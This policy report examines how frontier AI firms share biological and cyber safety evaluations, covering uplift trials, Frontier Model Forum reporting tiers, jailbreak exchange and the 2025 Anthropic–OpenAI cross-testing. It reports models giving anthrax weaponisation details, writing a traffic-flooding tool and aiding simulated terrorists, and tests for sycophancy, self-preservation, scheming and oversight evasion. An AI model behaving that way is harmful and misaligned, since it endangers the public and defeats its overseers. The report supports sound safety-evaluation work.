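| Result with AI | 5.2% completed the core tasks | More than 17% accuracy |
| Funders named | The Forum, Sentinel Bio and the Packard Foundation | None |

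Zhang and colleagues describe novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate than those without it, but that figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy itself rose by a factor of about 3.4. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1 percent without AI and 27.7 percent with it, beating the expert baseline of 22.2 percent. Only ten people did the written and multiple-choice tests, alternating between working with AI and without it. The other 47 did the coding and agent tasks, usually one each.

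The two studies gave participants some of the same models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so differences between models probably don't explain the difference in results. The difference in tasks is a better explanation. A novice can paste a written question into a model and copy the answer, and models working alone often scored higher than the people using them. A model can't examine a dish of dying cells directly. Participants could photograph one, but 40 percent of the AI group in the Active Site trial never uploaded an image, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

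In the computer-based study, AI helped on every benchmark except a virology design task, and that exception supports the same conclusion. Both groups received the key scientific paper for the task, and participants with AI scored slightly lower (53 percent against 58). Zhang and colleagues suspect that handing out the paper removed much of the advantage, since AI would otherwise have helped people find it. They also accidentally left out part of the instructions, so this result calls for some caution.

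The study gives results for several firms' models, but it is weak evidence that the firms cooperated. Its researchers came mainly from the AI company Scale AI and from SecureBio. They thank no member firm and mention no role for the Forum, and they could have done the same work without it.

SecureBio took part in nearly all of this work. It built the virology test, co-wrote the computer-based study, helped with the Active Site trial and won a second-round grant. If SecureBio is wrong about what stops novices, the mistake could therefore affect several firms' tests at once.

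The taxonomy wouldn't help a firm choose between the two studies. Both are controlled trials that mostly concern hazardous biological knowledge, so they largely fall in the same cell. A firm that saw the computer-based study there might think the cell was already covered and decide not to pay for a laboratory trial. It would then miss the evidence that novices who do far better on computer-based tasks may do only slightly better in the laboratory.

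## Whether one firm can rely on another's results

A firm that wants to drop a test because a competitor has run a similar one needs to see the competitor's result in some detail and have a reason to believe it. Competition between the firms makes both difficult. In March 2025 the Forum published guidance on who should see information from biological tests. Ten days later it announced an agreement under which its members exchange some safety information privately.

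### Who should see a biological test

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) sorts information by how widely a firm can safely share it.

| Tier | Who sees it | Examples | What a competitor could do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | The general method, a sample question with dangerous details removed, overall scores | Learn what kind of test the firm ran and build something similar |
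| Trusted networks | Government agencies, trusted researchers, key vendors, other AI developers | The full threat model, the detailed method, how testers got more out of the model | Rebuild the test fairly closely and judge how far to trust the result |
| Private | The developer, and others who need it for a decision | The private questions, a specific weakness in the model, training data | Run the same test, if the firm hands over the questions |

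Suppose Firm A has 200 private questions about growing viruses, and its model answers 62 percent of them correctly. Under the guidance, A would publish the score, the type of test and one disguised question. Firm B could not tell from this how its own model would do. With the middle tier of information, B would also know which attacker A had in mind and how A had prompted the model, so it could write 200 similar questions. B would have less to work out, but it would still have to pay experts to write and check the questions. It would avoid that cost only if A shared the questions themselves.

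The Forum puts private test sets in the most restricted tier, but a footnote adds that developers may consider sharing them through trusted networks, such as the Forum itself. So the Forum had thought of the exchange firms would need if they divided up test design, although it left each firm to decide whether to share.

Eight of the 18 kinds of information can move to another tier depending on what the test finds. If a model has crossed a threshold, researchers may publish little more than the overall level of risk. Some experts want more openness when a firm claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability, because outsiders need the evidence to check the claim. Competitors could therefore learn much more about a reassuring result than about an alarming one.

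The experts also disagreed about elicitation, the techniques testers use to get the best performance from a model. Many wanted firms to publish the details, but too few agreed, so the Forum designated them for sharing within trusted networks. It suggested that firms could still publish a rough measure of effort, such as the number of hours spent. That would help a competitor a little, since a low score after 500 hours is more reassuring than the same score after five.

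Firms did not follow all of this guidance at first. The three reports that Reed and colleagues compared came out within about three months of the guidance and still included no sample questions. Each report also gave some useful details that the others left out. Danger to the public probably doesn't explain all the omissions, because for many details at least one firm had decided that publishing was safe.

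Cyber tests seem to have no equivalent guidance. In September 2026, the Frontier Model Forum listed reporting tiers only for biology. The Forum says experts review its own cyber publications for dangerous information, but that doesn't establish what a member can send to a competitor.

### The agreement to share information

All the member firms signed the agreement, and only they could take part at first. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the Forum had spent about a year working out its scope and legal protections with the firms' experts and lawyers. Sharing is voluntary and covers three kinds of information:

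- Vulnerabilities are flaws that compromise a model's safety or security, such as a jailbreak.
- Threats are attempts to manipulate a frontier model or gain unauthorised access to it. A firm might pass on what it knows about a group of attackers and their methods.
- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack.

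An alarming test result fits best under capabilities of concern, but a reassuring one is harder to place because the firm has found nothing to be concerned about. It is unclear from the Forum's public descriptions whether members exchange reassuring results.

Alarming and reassuring results support different decisions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Firm A reports that its model has crossed a biological threshold. Firm B has a similar model and thinks there is an 80 percent chance that it has crossed too. Testing would cost B 5 units, and unnecessary safeguards would cost 10. If B adds the safeguards without testing, its expected waste is 0.2 × 10 = 2 units, less than the cost of the tests.

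Now suppose A's result was reassuring, and B thinks there is only a 5 percent chance that its own model is dangerous. If releasing a dangerous model without safeguards causes a loss of 1,000 units, skipping the tests has an expected loss of 50 units, so B should run them. Sharing alarming results could therefore let firms skip some tests by assuming their own models are dangerous, but the Forum hasn't reported a case of this.

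### What the members have exchanged

Little information about the exchange was public in its first year. Before announcing the agreement, the Forum had tried alerting researchers at other firms to jailbreaks that Anthropic had published and to OpenAI's threat reports. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, still described the details of how the agreement was implemented and used as unclear (*Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications*, 2025).

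The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reported that its members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test sets for dual-use prompts, which are requests that could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose. For example, a question about how a virus infects cells could come from a student or an attacker.

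The Forum's work under the agreement includes test sets for both biology and cyber. They are the closest publicly known thing to a test that members built together through the Forum. But the guidance concerns how a model should answer, so the sets probably test safeguards rather than a model's full capabilities. The Forum doesn't name the firms that contributed to the sets or say whether any firm runs them. It hoped to release more about them later in 2026, but its September publication list has no document devoted to them.

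The Forum doesn't mention any exchange of full test results. It says members shared "the covered information", which includes capabilities of concern, so firms may well have exchanged some findings about dangerous abilities. But all its specific examples are about attacks and protections.

The Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, lists nine permitted uses of shared information. One is to inform safety evaluations, including benchmarks and red-team exercises. A firm that receives a jailbreak can therefore turn it into a test of its own model. The list doesn't include using another firm's result in place of a test, though a generous reading of "inform" might cover deciding which tests to run.

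Firms may also use shared information to generate training data that fixes a known safety gap, but this can conflict with testing. If a firm receives 500 jailbreaks and trains its model to resist all of them, it can no longer use them to test how the model handles an unfamiliar attack. It would need to set some aside before training.

The Frontier Model Forum says that the exchange has led to concrete safety improvements at member firms, but it doesn't describe any. Its *FMF Information Sharing* lists three publications about the agreement, and none gives the number of items exchanged or how often firms exchanged them. Six firms could be in contact every week, or two of them could account for most of the exchanges. If members adopt the November jailbreak scale, they could at least report how many serious jailbreaks they had exchanged, without describing them.

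### Reasons to hold back

The danger of spreading harmful knowledge is a good reason not to publish a test, but a weaker reason to withhold it from another developer, whose biosecurity staff already handle similar material. The Forum includes other developers among its trusted networks. Sharing a test with each additional developer still adds some risk of a leak, and the Forum suggests that firms share specific weaknesses more widely only after fixing them or after a set time, such as 12 months. A 12-month delay would protect a model's users but make many results useless to competitors, given that ExploitBench saturated within months.

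Commercial secrecy is harder to deal with. The Forum warns that sharing soon loses its value if firms fear that it will put them at a competitive disadvantage or expose them to penalties or lawsuits. It proposes a legal and technical system to protect intellectual property, along with the limits on use. Those limits probably work better for test sets than for results. If a firm's staff learn that a competitor's unreleased model is much better at finding software flaws, they can't easily forget that when they plan their own products.

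A firm might share less with other firms in private if sharing created a duty to file an official report with regulators. The Forum therefore wants governments to keep voluntary sharing separate from mandatory incident reporting. That would make firms more willing to talk to each other, but outsiders would know less about what the firms shared.

Competition law restricts some kinds of cooperation between rivals, but the Forum's members have exchanged information under a system that the Forum says complies with antitrust law. Meserole told the House subcommittee that effective sharing depends on clear guidance about what antitrust and export-control law allows.

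Dividing the design of tests among firms may carry less legal risk than relying on one another's results. If one firm gives another a benchmark, both remain free to do as much testing as they like. But if six firms agree that only one of them will test for a certain danger, a regulator might see that as an agreement to do less safety work. Neither Meserole nor the Forum explains which kinds of cooperation the law allows.

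Unequal tooling is the remaining obstacle. The Forum acknowledged in its cyber report that developers' different tools make scores hard to compare. A 2025 exercise by Anthropic and OpenAI shows how much trouble this can cause even when both firms want to cooperate.

### When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran some of their internal tests on each other's public models. Both firms relaxed some of the safety filters around their models for this. They published their findings on 27 August. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) covers Anthropic's tests of four OpenAI models, including o3 and GPT-4.1. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

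The exercise mainly tested alignment, roughly whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Anthropic looked for sycophancy (agreeing with users too readily), attempts at self-preservation, cooperation with harmful requests and the ability to evade oversight. OpenAI tested how well Claude handled conflicting instructions, resisted jailbreaks and avoided making up facts. It also tested for scheming, in which a model secretly works against the people using it.

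Biology and cyber came up only as subjects of harmful requests. Anthropic had an AI agent play the user in long simulated conversations, and another model scored how far the tested model cooperated. One score covered terrorism and weapons of mass destruction. In separate automated tests, GPT-4.1 gave details of how to weaponise anthrax, and Claude Opus 4 wrote a tool for flooding a website with traffic.

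These tests measured whether the models were willing to help, not whether the help would have worked or gone beyond what a person could find online. In the Forum's terms, they were closer to safeguard evaluations than to tests of maximal capability. Neither firm reported running anything like the Virology Capabilities Test or a cyber range on the other's models, so the results gave neither firm a reason to skip a test of biological or cyber capability.

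Anthropic had trouble with tools when it tested OpenAI's models. Bowman and colleagues used software designed for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes with tools in about 6 percent of all transcripts. In a test of covert sabotage, the software discarded the models' hidden reasoning between steps. The Claude models succeeded much more often than OpenAI's, but Bowman and colleagues attributed most of the difference to how well each model could work with the software. The same problem could make a dangerous model look harmless in a cyber range.

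OpenAI had trouble with its grader and with the choice of attacks. In one test, it tried about 20 variations of each of 60 forbidden questions, or roughly 1,200 attempts. The Claude models seemed slightly less resistant than o3. OpenAI then checked a large selection of the errors by hand and concluded that most of the gap came from the automated grader, which had marked some careful refusals as failures. A firm that saw only the scores would have overestimated the difference between the models.

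In another test, OpenAI replayed to Claude conversations written by people who had worked out how to mislead OpenAI's own models. Claude did very well, which OpenAI had expected because nobody had designed the attacks for Claude. The result was therefore poor evidence of how Claude would handle someone who had studied its weaknesses.

The results were also soon out of date. By the time the findings came out, OpenAI had launched GPT-5 and Anthropic had tested Claude Opus 4.1. Neither firm could have used the exercise in place of its own pre-release tests of its newer model.

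Still, the exercise shows that two competitors can give each other fairly deep access. A biological version would provide the independent check that is missing when each firm tests only its own model, and it would take few extra resources if the firms already had the tests. Using the earlier example's figures (10 units to build a test, 1 to run it), two firms that each built four tests and ran them on their own models would use 2 × 4 × 11 = 88 units. If they also ran each other's tests, each model would undergo eight tests and the total would be 96 units, compared with 176 if each firm built and ran all eight itself.

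The firms drew different lessons about the effort involved. OpenAI found the tests fairly straightforward to run but wanted standard software for them. Bowman and colleagues thought that direct coordination took a lot of organising, and they expected it to remain a small part of Anthropic's safety testing. They thought that releasing tests openly would reach more developers, and Anthropic has released several of its alignment tests. It is harder to release biological questions that could help an attacker.

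A firm can also pay for ordinary access to a competitor's model and test it without an exchange. The Frontier Model Forum describes relative assessments as comparisons with "previously evaluated models", which needn't be the firm's own. Amazon and Meta would have the most reason to do this, because both set their biological thresholds relative to other available tools. If a new Amazon model did worse on every relevant test than a competitor's model already on sale, Amazon could argue that its model added little danger. But safeguards might lower the competitor's scores, and Amazon would still have to run the tests on its own model.

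### Outside testers

Firms that don't want a competitor to see their models can use an outside tester. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes three functions for these testers. They can confirm a developer's work, for example by repeating a test or checking its reasoning. They can test a model with their own methods, which the Forum calls robustness. Or they can supplement the developer's staff by designing a test in a field the firm doesn't know well.

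Four organisations do much of this work in biology and cyber, and each deals with several developers.

| Tester | Main subject | Work for the member firms | Likely function |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecureBio | Biology | Built tests that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have used, and tested OpenAI's models | All three |
| Irregular | Cyber | Built tests that Anthropic and OpenAI have used, and assessed GPT-6 Astra | Robustness and supplementation |
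| UK AI Security Institute | Cyber, among others | Tested Anthropic's and OpenAI's models on its ranges | Robustness |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Cyber, biological and chemical dangers | Has agreements with major developers | Depends on the test |

These organisations specialise to some extent. SecureBio concentrates on biology and Irregular on cyber, so a firm that hires both isn't paying twice for the same expertise. Within cyber, the UK institute's ranges and Irregular's shorter challenges measure partly different things. But nothing public indicates that the testers agreed on who would do what. In August 2025 the Frontier Model Forum said the field still had to develop ways for developers and testers to work together, including rules for sharing findings.

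Some of the repetition is deliberate. SecureBio's virology retest of o1 and o3 caught a difference that OpenAI had missed, which shows how useful replication can be. The Forum says replication more often focuses on surprising results or scores near a threshold, because repeating everything takes too much time and computing power. The tester may also need a nearly identical version of the model and complete records of the original test, including the exact prompts, and these are often hard to get.

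An outside tester's approval could make one firm's result more credible to another. A competitor has an interest in describing its own model as safe, and the Forum warns of common errors in safety arguments, such as treating a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety. The tester could check for these errors. Firm B would then have more reason to believe Firm A's claims about A's model, but it would still know little about its own model.

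Results are easier to compare when one tester runs several firms' models through the same test. Meserole, citing the UK institute, said that a version of GPT-5.5 had the highest success rate per token across a range of autonomous cyber tasks. The tester still has to get good performance from models with different needs, which was the problem Anthropic had with OpenAI's models.

A central tester also needs fewer agreements. Six firms would need 15 agreements for every pair to exchange results, but only six if each dealt with one institute. The US centre could play this role, because many developers already have voluntary channels to it. But Meserole describes those channels as bilateral, so the centre may learn about several firms' models without the firms learning about one another's.

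Outside testers take over some of the firms' work, especially the design of tests. This divides the work between developers and specialists, but not among the developers themselves. The Forum says that outside assessments complement a firm's internal testing and don't replace it. It also found few organisations that could do this work rigorously and securely, and few people who know both a dangerous subject and how to get the best performance from a model.

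### Other causes of similar tests

With so few specialists, firms would probably end up with similar tests even if they never spoke to each other. Shared suppliers explain why OpenAI's virology testing moved closer to Anthropic's, and why xAI uses the same test without belonging to the Forum. The Forum's taxonomy doesn't explain either fact, because it names no particular test.

Regulation is another possible cause. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, asks developers of the most capable models to assess the risk of cyberattacks and of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm. The code may make later tests more alike, but it is a weaker explanation for the biological benchmarks that firms already shared in spring 2025, although drafts were public by then.

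The US executive order of June 2026, which came later still, set out a plan for classified cyber benchmarks. It also gave federal agencies until 1 August to adopt a voluntary framework for reviewing models before release, according to Homeland Security News Wire. A firm would want to know in advance how its model would probably do on the government's tests, but it couldn't practise on classified questions. Six firms might therefore each build a private imitation of the same test, adding to the duplication.

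Government attention may also lead firms to neglect the same subjects. The US centre's agreements with developers cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, much the same dangers that the firms' own frameworks emphasise. Homeland Security News Wire carried the results of a pilot benchmark from Tech Against Terrorism, which works against terrorist use of the internet. Almost a third of the models' answers meaningfully helped users posing as people preparing terrorist activity. The article found no plans to systematically test how leading models respond to such requests.
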